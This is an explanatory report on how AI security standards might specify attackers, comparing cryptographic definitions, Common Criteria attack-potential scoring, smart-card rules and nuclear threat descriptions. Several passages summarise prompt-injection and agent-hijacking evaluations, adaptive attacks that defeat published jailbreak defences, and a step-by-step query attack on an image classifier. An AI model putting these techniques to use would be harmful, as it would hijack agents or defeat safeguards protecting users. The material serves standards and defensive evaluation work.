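# Specifying attacker models in AI security standards

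## What an attacker model is, and why a security standard needs one

An attacker model describes the attacker that a system should withstand: what they want, what they can reach, what they know, how skilled they are, and how much time and money they can spend. Cryptographers have reasoned about such attackers for well over a century. Standards for smart cards, nuclear plants, factory control systems and biometric readers each describe them in their own way, and standards for artificial intelligence (AI) now need a way to describe them too. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for the engineers who draft the Internet's technical specifications, notes that an attacker with enough dedication and resources can defeat nearly every system. A standard that requires a product to be "secure" without specifying the attacker therefore sets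 a requirement that no product can meet and no laboratory can check.

Programmers use Claude Fable 5.1, a large language model that Anthropic released in September 2026, as a coding agent that reads files, writes code and runs commands for them. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a file or web page and the agent carries it out as if its user had asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes two tests of this, both run by the testing company Gray Swan. In the first, which drew on a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, an attacker with 15 tries at a coding task had a 0.3% chance of success. The second used an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and had 200 tries at each scenario. It succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios, or 18 of 40 when Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions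 were switched on.

The scenarios differed between the two tests, so the attacker may not account for the whole gap. An older experiment isolates the attacker's effect better. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested an agent built on a 2024 Claude model. They first used attacks from a public test suite, then attacks they had designed for that model with the UK AI Security Institute. The strongest public attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks its designers had held back while developing it. The agent was mostly secure against an attacker who copies known attacks, but not against one who studies it first.

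### The parts of an attacker model

An attacker model starts with the attacker's goal, because the goal determines what counts as a successful attack. CAISI gave its hijacked agent five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks were far above and below that, and the tasks also varied widely in how much damage they would do. If a standard requires only that an agent "resists hijacking", the tester has to choose among these goals, and the choice can determine the result.

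Access is what the attacker can reach: the public interface, the documents a system reads, its training data, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the building itself. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) covers three kinds of attacker with different access. A supply-chain adversary can tamper with the components developers use to build a system, an outside attacker can send requests to a running service, and an insider can read or alter data that their job allows them to handle. The framework assumes that an attacker in the right position can repeat a technique at will, and it leaves out what the attacker stands to gain and whether they change tactics. Its results therefore show which routes are open under a given set of controls, but not how capable a person would have to be to use one.

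The remaining parts of an attacker model are the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and ability to adapt. Knowledge covers the system's design and its defences. Skill is separate from knowledge, because someone may have the complete source code without knowing how to use it in an attack. Resources are time, money, staff, computing power and the number of queries the attacker can send, and a stated limit on them is called an attack budget. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer products, combine several of these factors into one score, the attack potential. The ability to adapt is whether the attacker may look at the defence and design a new attack around it. The CAISI experiment changed little besides this ability, and the success rate rose sevenfold.

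A threat model is broader than an attacker model. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats a security problem as the interaction of an adversary, an asset worth attacking and a vulnerability that gives the adversary access to it. A threat model describes all three and the possible attacks, while an attacker model describes only the adversary. Usage varies, and Rescorla and Korver use "threat model" to mean the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has, which is an attacker model in the sense used here.

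In Rescorla and Korver's example, the Internet attacker controls the wire between two computers and can read, delete, alter or forge anything that crosses it, but has not taken over either computer. That limit matters as much as the attacker's powers. Rescorla and Korver wanted designers to rule some threats out explicitly, and protecting a conversation is extraordinarily hard when the attacker controls one of the two machines. An explicit limit also helps a buyer decide what to do when a system falls short. In *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols*, von Hippel (2025) writes that a protocol that fails under a realistic attacker model can be repaired, or used only where such an attack is impossible. To restrict its use in this way, the buyer has to know which attacker the designers had in mind.

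### White-box, black-box and adaptive attackers

People who test AI systems classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know, for instance, how a model is built but not its weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. Testers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system fares in the worst case.

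Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker also knows the training data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the architecture and weights, can watch the model's internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. It does not list training data. It also divides black-box attackers into those who see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible output and those who see only the finished text. A clause that requires resistance to "white-box attacks" or "black-box attacks" without further detail therefore does not fully specify what the attacker knows or can see.

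An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can know how a defence works without having access to the model's weights, and some of the adaptive methods that Nasr and colleagues used need no gradients. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their designers' tests, but when Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. Two defences that work by marking or repeating trusted text let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A fixed set measures whether a defence stops known attacks, which its designers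 could read about beforehand.

The reason for granting the attacker this much knowledge goes back to the military telegraph. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for army ciphers. The second held that a system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system" (quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Designs leak through capture, defection or patient study, and an army can change a key overnight but cannot redesign its cipher every time. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle don't have to publish a design, but they should assess its security as though the enemy had a copy.

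Nasr and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to AI by assuming that the attacker knows how each defence works. This is a harder test for AI defences than for ciphers, because many AI defences have no equivalent of a key. If a filter relies on attackers not knowing which phrases it catches, its only secret is its design, which the principle assumes the attacker knows. Model weights are also secret, but they are the asset being protected, and a developer cannot replace them after a theft as quickly as a cryptographic key.

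### Why two laboratories need the same attacker

A standard is a document of requirements, usually written by a committee, and is not binding by itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe their own text as voluntary guidance without the force of law. A certification scheme specifies which laboratories may test a product, what method they use, and who signs the certificate. The procedure for deciding whether a product or organisation meets a standard is called conformity assessment. A law can make certification compulsory, or give an advantage to those who follow a standard. In the European Union, once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, products that comply with it are presumed to conform with the law behind it. Vague wording in a standard can therefore determine whether a company may sell its product.

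Suppose a standard requires that "the agent shall resist prompt injection". One laboratory runs the public test suite against CAISI's agent and measures an attack success rate of 11%. A second laboratory designs its own attacks and measures 81%. Both have followed the wording honestly, but if the pass mark is 20% they return opposite verdicts, and a developer who can choose between them has a reason to choose the first. The number of attempts also affects the result. When CAISI attempted each of its five malicious tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Nasr and colleagues met the same problem in their research. They found no common test procedure among the 12 defences, followed the original set-up of each, and warned that the resulting figures do not necessarily support comparisons between defences.

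Simple arithmetic cannot convert a test result for one attack budget into a result for another. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, an attacker with *n* tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With Claude Fable 5.1's detectors on, 2.05% of Gray Swan's attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula gives about a 98% chance of success within 200 tries, or 39 of 40 scenarios broken. The attacker actually broke 18, because its successes clustered in some scenarios while others held through all 200 tries. The standard therefore has to specify the attack budget before testing begins.

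### An attacker stated in full: NIST's call for post-quantum cryptography

Cryptography has an example of how complete an attacker model can be. In December 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to submit new encryption and digital signature methods that would survive quantum computers, and its call described the attacker those methods had to face. The description has lasted. When a member of NIST's public forum could not find the official definition of NIST's security categories eight years later, Schuetze (2024), in *security category reference*, directed them to that call.

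For general-purpose encryption, NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* sets the standard of "semantic security" under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. Cryptographers define this as a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key. They may submit ciphertexts (encrypted messages) of their own making and read the decryptions.
2. They choose two messages of equal length and receive the encryption of one of them, picked at random.
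3. They may go on requesting decryptions of anything except that one ciphertext, and may base each request on earlier answers.
4. They guess which message it holds.

If *b* is the true choice and *b′* the guess, the attacker's advantage is |Pr[*b′* = *b*] − ½|, the margin over tossing a coin. The scheme is secure if every attacker within the budget has a negligible advantage. The definition specifies the attacker's goal, access and ability to adapt. It doesn't specify skill because it covers every possible attacker with those resources, including the most skilled.

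The budget has two parts, and the first limits queries. NIST let submitters assume that the attacker obtains decryptions of no more than 2⁶⁴ chosen ciphertexts. A machine answering a billion requests a second would need about 585 years to supply that many. For signatures, where the attacker tries to forge one, the same limit applies to the number of messages the attacker can get signed. NIST reserved the right to consider attacks that exceed the limit. It also matched the attacker to the use. For keys that are used once and then discarded, it was willing to consider schemes that withstand only a weaker attacker, who cannot obtain any decryptions.

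The other part is computation. The usual practice was to give a scheme's strength in "bits", but NIST saw two obstacles. Someone might discover a new quantum algorithm, and nobody knew what quantum computers would cost or how fast they would run. So NIST defined five categories by comparison with widely used ciphers and hash functions. Breaking a scheme in a given category must take at least about as many computational resources as solving the category's reference problem, on every measure that NIST considers relevant in practice.

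| Category | Reference problem | Classical gates | Quantum gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁷⁰ / MAXDEPTH |
| 2 | Finding a collision in SHA3-256 | 2¹⁴⁶ | no figure |
| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key | 2²⁰⁷ | 2²³³ / MAXDEPTH |
| 4 | Finding a collision in SHA3-384 | 2²¹⁰ | no figure |
| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key | 2²⁷² | 2²⁹⁸ / MAXDEPTH |

AES is the standard cipher for bulk data, and the number after its name is the key length in bits. SHA3 is a family of hash functions, which reduce any file to a short fingerprint. A collision is two different files with the same fingerprint. A gate is one elementary logical operation, and MAXDEPTH is the longest chain of gates that the attacker's quantum computer can perform one after another. NIST's plausible values for MAXDEPTH ranged from 2⁴⁰, about what the quantum computer designs of the time might perform in a year,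 through 2⁶⁴, to at most 2⁹⁶, which would take an imagined machine with atom-sized parts a thousand years.

The table includes MAXDEPTH because a quantum key search must run its steps in sequence. Grover's algorithm finds one key among *N* in roughly √*N* steps, so an attacker limited to *D* steps in a row can search about *D*² keys per machine and needs *N*/*D*² machines. Together the machines perform *N*/*D* steps, so a lower limit increases the total work. For AES-128, the attack takes 2¹³⁰ gates if MAXDEPTH is 2⁴⁰ and 2¹⁰⁶ if it is 2⁶⁴.

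Defining the categories relative to AES and SHA also means that NIST doesn't have to predict the future cost of computing. If computing becomes cheaper, breaking the new scheme and breaking AES generally both become cheaper, so the comparison can still hold.

### Why most of security cannot be this exact

Confidence in AES rests in large part on years of failed attempts to break it. NIST did not require its submitters to prove anything, and remarked that security proofs generally depend on unproven assumptions. Proof therefore does not seem to fully explain the difference between cryptography and machine learning, although Vassilev and colleagues lean towards that explanation. They contrast cryptographic algorithms that mathematicians can formally prove secure with machine learning, where the widely used algorithms have no such proofs and most defences rest on experiment.

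Cryptographers can define an attacker precisely for three reasons. The attacker interacts with a cipher only by sending and receiving messages, so the definition can list every permitted move. Success is clear-cut, since a forged signature either verifies or does not. The effort an attack requires can be measured by counting operations. NIST's call is less precise where these conditions do not hold. It has a short passage on side-channel attacks, in which the attacker learns a key by timing a device or measuring its power use, and another on misuse through coding errors and faulty random numbers, but it assigns no categories or gate counts to either. NIST describes resistance to misuse as "desirable, although ill-defined".

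AI systems meet hardly any of these conditions. An attacker can write anything that language allows, and people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. The attacker's effort also can't be measured in countable units such as logic gates, because some of it is human ingenuity. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where automated methods struggled. Where computation does matter, the amounts are small by cryptographic standards. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence lacks the kind of hardness that protects a cipher if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours.

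They also set no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. That is reasonable for research, but a certifier who did the same would probably have to fail every system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some were hijacked far more often than others, and a buyer would want to know which. A standard needs to limit the attacker to show such differences, and outside cryptography its drafters have to set those limits by judgement.

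### Two ways to get the attacker wrong

A security standard can specify controls without specifying the attacker they are meant to stop. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, objects to standards that would have developers "adequately protect" their model weights, and recommends measurable controls such as encryption and network separation. These controls are an improvement, but they still do not specify an attacker. Encrypting a disk stops a burglar who steals it but not an administrator who holds the key, so a rule that requires encryption without naming an attacker in effect assumes the burglar. The burglar is then an implicit attacker, meaning one that a requirement presupposes but does not describe. Without a description, testers cannot reproduce the attacker and critics cannot dispute the choice.

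Drafters can also describe an attacker carefully but fail to match the people who attack such systems. The Internet attacker in Rescorla and Korver's 2003 guidelines was sound for its time. Barnes, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, later started with an idealised attacker who only eavesdrops, then added capabilities to match mass-surveillance attacks that had since come to light. In 2020, a proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that publishes Internet standards, argued that protocol designers were relying on users' own devices to be secure, though nobody had defined what that security meant.

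AI security tests can assume an attacker who is weaker or stronger than real ones. Researchers have often studied attackers who may alter an image only within a fixed mathematical distance, a limit that real attackers don't have to respect. Testing against a fixed list of old attacks is also too weak, because it represents an attacker who never learns. Gray Swan's automated attacker is stronger than a typical real one, since it practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 tries at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers typically don't know the system they are targeting, and that each further attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

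## Common Criteria: rating attacks by time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment

The Common Criteria describe the attacker with a points table, and laboratories use versions of this table to certify products such as smart cards and payment terminals. The Common Criteria descend from the "Orange Book", which the US Department of Defense wrote in the 1980s to grade the security of computer systems.

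An evaluation covers one exact version and configuration of a product, called the target of evaluation. The developer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, which threats it faces and which functions counter them. An accredited laboratory examines the product and tries to break it, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The attacker's goal comes from the security target, because an attack counts only if it defeats a function the developer claimed there.

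The developer also chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The product must resist an attacker with "Basic" attack potential at the first two levels, "Enhanced-Basic" at the third, "Moderate" at the fourth and "High" at the fifth. The first two levels assume the same attacker and differ only in how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product. The laboratory sees more of the product as the level rises. ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, lists what the developer must provide. At AVA_VAN.1 this is the product, its user guidance and the security target, and the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses. AVA_VAN.2 adds the design documents, AVA_VAN.3 adds a selected part of the implementation, such as source code, and the two highest levels require all of the implementation.

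### The points and the bands

The arithmetic is in an annex to the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The evaluator scores an attack on five factors:

- Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.
- Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies when separate steps need experts in different fields.
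- Knowledge of the product is inside information. Restricted information circulates under non-disclosure agreements, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical information.
- Window of opportunity is the access an attack needs, in time and in units of the product. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten units, "moderate" less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and "difficult" at least a month or at least a hundred units.
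- Equipment ranges from what anyone can buy or download to bespoke tools that are very expensive or that suppliers sell only under control.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time (upper limit: points) | 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; no limit: 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
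| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not possible |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The attack potential is the sum of the factor values, which can reach 57. The evaluator may choose a value between two entries when a factor falls near a boundary. This sum determines which levels the product can still pass.

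| Total for a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The lowest-scoring successful attack determines the result. If a developer aims for AVA_VAN.5 and the laboratory breaks the product with an attack rated at 21 points, the product fails, though it could have passed at AVA_VAN.4. A product can still be certified if an attack above the chosen level succeeds. The laboratory records that attack as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit.

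Unusually for an attacker model, the Common Criteria rating does not describe a particular person. An attack that takes a layman four months scores 13 points, as does one that takes an expert a day and some sensitive information. The scores are equal because one factor can often replace another, as when better equipment saves time. Motivation adds no points. The methodology counts it as part of attack potential in principle, but evaluators can rarely derive a probability of attack from it.

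The knowledge factor departs from Kerckhoffs's principle, under which designers assume that attackers know the design. An attack that needs critical information scores 11 points for that alone, which puts it above the Basic band. A developer therefore gets credit for keeping the information secret and loses that credit if it leaks. For example, a white-box attack on an AI model whose weights only a few employees can read would score 11 points for knowledge, dropping to zero if the weights were published.

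### Smart cards: finding an attack and repeating it

The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators are expected to adjust them to the technology. The smart card industry made its own adjustments long ago. Its document was already on version 2.9 when it appeared as Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), which evaluators had to follow. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the current European version, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, in 2025.

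The main change is that the evaluator scores every attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation, and adds the two scores. Identification means finding the attack and showing that it succeeds, and it ends with a script that describes each step. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another card, and the evaluator assumes that a different person does this using the script.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
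|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; a day 1/3; a week 2/4; a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; the top grade, "critical+", 9/not practical |
| Access, in samples | under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
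| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Special test samples | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

A total of 15 points or less receives no rating. A card resists a Basic attacker if the total is at least 16, an Enhanced-Basic attacker if it is at least 21, a Moderate attacker if it is at least 25, and a High attacker if it is at least 31.

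Scoring the two phases separately matters because finding an attack can take far more effort than repeating it. An expert may need months with a microscope to extract a key from one card, but if every card holds the same master key, the script already contains it, and the evaluator may give no points for exploitation. A week's work scores 2 points for the person who finds the attack and 4 for the person who repeats it, because an attack that is slow on every new card is less of a threat than one that is slow only the first time.

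ENISA also replaces some of the generic descriptions with figures. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 specialised, and above that bespoke. A high-end graphics card, the usual hardware for attacking AI models, counts as standard. If a maker expects to produce *n* smart cards, ENISA treats finding an attack as impractical once it requires 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. For 20,000 cards, that limit is 1,025 samples.

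The last row of the table covers samples with some protections switched off, or with keys the evaluators already know. Evaluators may ask for these because a full attack on the real card would take too long. They calculate the score with and without the samples and normally take the lower. If a laboratory testing an AI system asked the developer to switch off a filter, it would likewise have to judge how much that had helped the attack.

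ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) sets specific rules for products in tamper-resistant cases, such as payment terminals. It also scores the two phases separately, but with different points and bands, and it counts labour in eight-hour days. If a machine runs unattended, the evaluator divides its running time by three.

### Expert groups and the EU scheme

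Chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies compile a shared catalogue of attacks on smart cards, because a points table alone would leave each laboratory to decide which attacks to try. The catalogue includes reading a chip's memory under a microscope, upsetting a calculation with a laser or a voltage spike, and deducing a key from power consumption. ENISA requires evaluators to consider every example in the catalogue, though not to carry out each one, and encourages them to look for new attacks. The public text only outlines the attacks. Certification bodies keep the detailed descriptions and can supply worked examples of ratings for reference.

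Much of this work comes from a hardware attacks group under SOG-IS, an agreement among European certification authorities. ENISA based its 2025 smart card text on the group's, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The groups update equipment ratings as tools become cheaper. The first laboratory to develop a new technique counts the development time, but after a date that certification bodies agree on, no laboratory can count it again. A card's rating can therefore fall even if the card stays the same. ETSI warns developers that a system that resists a High attacker at launch may later resist only a Basic one.

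The European Union uses this system in the EUCC, its first cybersecurity certification scheme, which the European Commission adopted in January 2024. The scheme has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, a paper by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro from Italy's national cybersecurity agency, maps "substantial" to AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. A buyer who sees only "high" on a certificate therefore cannot tell whether the product withstood an Enhanced-Basic attacker or a High one.

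The Commission adopted the smart card and security box documents along with the scheme, which made them part of EU law. Their wording has since become stricter. ENISA's 2023 version of the security box document offered "guidance metrics", whereas the 2025 version sets metrics that evaluators must follow. ENISA published the 2025 versions of both documents with a notice that they would become binding only when the Commission added them to the EUCC regulation.

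### A worked example: a classifier in a sealed printer

Attacks on AI systems often take many attempts, but the table has no row for attempts. The Common Criteria convert them into time. The methodology's example is a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7-6-5-4. In the worst case a user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, minus 14 runs, or 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

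The methodology gives this attack 1 point and places it below Basic. But its own tables allot 1 point for the time and another for "easy" access, and the Basic band starts at 0.

The same conversion works for a query-based attack on a classifier, in which the attacker sends an input, sees the answer and uses it to choose the next input. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sealed office printer uses a built-in image classifier to detect and refuse banknotes, and an attacker wants to print one. The attacker can't read the model and sees only whether the printer accepts or refuses a file. They start with a file that it accepts and alter it step by step towards the banknote, keeping a change only if the printer still accepts the result. A proficient attacker spends a week adapting published code, and the attack then takes 50,000 queries.

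The table scores three versions of this attack. In the first, the attacker buys the printer, which answers one query a second. In the second, the maker has slowed it to one query a minute. In the third, the maker also rents it only to print shops, so the attacker has to run the queries on a shop's machine for five weeks.

| Factor | Bought, one query a second | Bought, one query a minute | In a shop, one query a minute |
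|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | about 8 days: 2 | about 42 days: 7 | about 42 days: 7 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | proficient: 3 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Attack potential required | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | High |
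| Highest level the product can pass | none | AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.4 |

The classifier is the same in all three columns, and only the speed and sale of the printer differ. The ratings are reasonable for judging whether this product is safe to use in this setting. They would mislead a buyer who wanted to know how well the model resists manipulation, or who planned to put the same model behind a fast public interface.

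### What the points leave out

The query count hardly affects the score. With the faster printer, 500 queries and 500,000 queries both bring the total time to between one and two weeks, and both score 2 points. A developer could therefore make the classifier take a thousand times more queries to fool without raising the score. If the printer disabled itself after 1,000 queries, the attacker would have to buy 50 printers. That would make the window of opportunity "moderate" and add 4 points, but the total of 9 would still fall in the Basic band.

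The table also has no row for success rates. Evaluators classify attacks as successful or unsuccessful, while most tests of AI systems report how often an attack succeeds. The basic model in the generic methodology excludes reliance on unlikely chance, although an evaluator may cite it to justify a different rating. ENISA accounts for chance through the number of cards an attack needs. If an attack succeeds on only some cards, the attacker needs more samples and the score rises. This suits a laser that usually destroys the chip, but not the printer, where the attacker loses about a second when a file is refused.

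The sum also leaves out damage. Malacario and colleagues point out that the Common Criteria assume the maximum impact for every attack. This is often reasonable for a smart card, since an attacker who has the key has everything. But the damage from a hijacked AI agent varies widely by task, while the attack potential may stay the same.

Some of these gaps affect ordinary software too. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) objects that evaluators apply the smart card tables to products they weren't designed for. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices. Smart card attackers usually have the card physically, whereas attackers of connected devices mostly work remotely, and the number of samples matters little to them. The greatest danger is an attack that spreads easily from one connected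 device to many.

O'Donoghue gives the example of an attack on the protected area of Qualcomm phone chips that chained four vulnerabilities. Each alone scored only 6 to 8 points for identification. The evaluator scores the whole chain once and normally uses the highest level of expertise and equipment that any step needs, so the extra steps mainly add time, which is worth at most 6 points in the identification phase. Yet successful remote attacks of this kind are rare, and almost every known one needed several vulnerabilities. The GlobalPlatform group plans a catalogue and a rating method that cover software attacks, and it lists AI agents as a new influence on how long an attack takes.

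### How far the rating depends on the evaluator

Critics have long called the vulnerability analysis too abstract and subjective, and Malacario and colleagues designed their study with this problem in mind. They tried to estimate attack potential automatically from CVSS, a widely used score for the severity of software flaws. Their agency's laboratory had rated many flaws, but they used only 20 that a single evaluator had found, because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. Two simple formulas each put 12 of the 20 in the right band, which is weak evidence about the formulas because the sample is so small. It is more significant that people who work in certification were concerned enough about differences between evaluators to use only one evaluator's findings.

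The car industry has found the same difficulty. Its cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, offers attack potential as one of three ways to rate how feasible an attack is, with five factors and point values close to the generic ones. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. Against the same unprotected chip, the attack could receive any of the standard's four ratings, depending on whether the attacker was the first to develop the technique or was following a published procedure, and on whether they owned the car or had to remove and replace a part unnoticed. The difference in access alone changes the score by 10 points.

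More careful scoring would not remove these disagreements, because they are about which attacker to assume. Breier and Hou deal with them by specifying the attacker before scoring. They define five profiles, including the car's owner, a workshop and a thief with a few minutes' access, and assign a window of opportunity to each. They also don't count a component as resistant to a hardware attack until someone has produced the required evidence.

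The printer example shows that a smaller decision can also change the rating. Under ENISA's security box rules, the attacker's week of work and a third of the unattended running time come to about 45 hours, worth 3 points. Add 1 for a proficient attacker, 1 for standard equipment and 4 for a fully operational printer, and identification scores 9. Someone else then sends the finished file to a second printer, which scores 2 for equipment and 4 for the printer. The total is 15, so the product resists a Basic attacker, though it failed at every level under the generic table. Suppose the evaluator decides that a demonstration model would have been enough for identification. That scores 2 instead of 4, the total falls to 13, and the product has no rating. The document does not yet include advice on software attacks, so the evaluator cannot use it to choose between the two scores.

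Defenders of the system can answer that no evaluator decides alone. The laboratory has to justify each value in its report, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body rules if they cannot agree. All three can compare a new attack with catalogues and reference ratings. To keep laboratories consistent, ENISA also suggests how long testing should take, about three person-months for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5.

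This is a good answer for smart cards, where the same specialists have studied similar products for years, but a weaker one for AI. A catalogue helps only with attacks that resemble its entries, and the NIST catalogue of attacks on AI sorts them by type without assigning them points. A shared AI catalogue would also become outdated quickly if attackers kept designing new attacks around each defence.

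### Attempts to rate attacks on machine learning

Few researchers have applied this kind of rating to machine learning, except in the graded attacks that laboratories use on biometric readers. Attack potential is meant to measure how feasible an attack is where the system runs. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) observe in *FRAME* that evaluations of attacks on machine learning overlook this feasibility and concentrate on technical robustness.

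The closest published case concerns self-driving cars. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 security papers on vehicle cameras and the models that interpret their images. The attacks ranged from stickers that make a model misread an object to lasers that blind the sensor. The papers made such varied assumptions about the attacker that the feasibility of the attacks was hard to compare, so the review classified the risks under ISO/SAE 21434. A common scale like this can compare a sticker attack with a laser attack, which a robustness score for the model alone cannot do.

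According to Breier and Hou, Schröder and Breier used separate indicators for the damage from an attack and the attacker's effort when they studied models in automated driving. They concluded that no single value could express the effort. If that holds for other AI systems, a standard could still use the five factors as separate limits on the attacker, but adding them up would hide important differences.

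## Nuclear plants and industrial control systems: attackers described by type

Common Criteria evaluators score an attack regardless of who carries it out, while nuclear regulators and the engineers who secure industrial control systems describe a type of attacker in words. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat, the adversary that every US nuclear power plant must be able to defend against. Under IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial control systems, the plant's owner instead chooses one of four types of attacker for each part of the plant.

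### The attacker in the nuclear rules

The public description of the design basis threat takes up about a page of the federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, as of July 2026). The attackers it describes want to sabotage a plant and release radiation, or to steal material that could go into a nuclear weapon. They may arrive as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, or as individuals at separate points. They have military training, are "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to look for. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and have vehicles for land and water. An insider helps them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining in the violence. The rule also lists an internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land, a bomb on a boat, and "a cyber attack".

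This covers most parts of an attacker model, but it gives no numbers, such as how many people attack, how much explosive they bring or how long they have prepared. The public text doesn't describe the cyberattack, so the attacker could be an amateur or a foreign intelligence service. Including cyberattack was nonetheless deliberate. In *Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*, Klein voted for the current version of the rule and specifically supported its explicit mention of cyberattack.

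The NRC withholds the numbers. In April 2003 it sent plant operators a fuller description, which it treats as "safeguards information", a protected category for details that could help someone plan an attack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined those details in a classified report and published the rest of its review as *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). There is a clear reason for secrecy, since attackers who knew how many opponents a plant is prepared for could bring more. But outsiders can't judge whether the number is sensible, and GAO found that secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to calm public concern.

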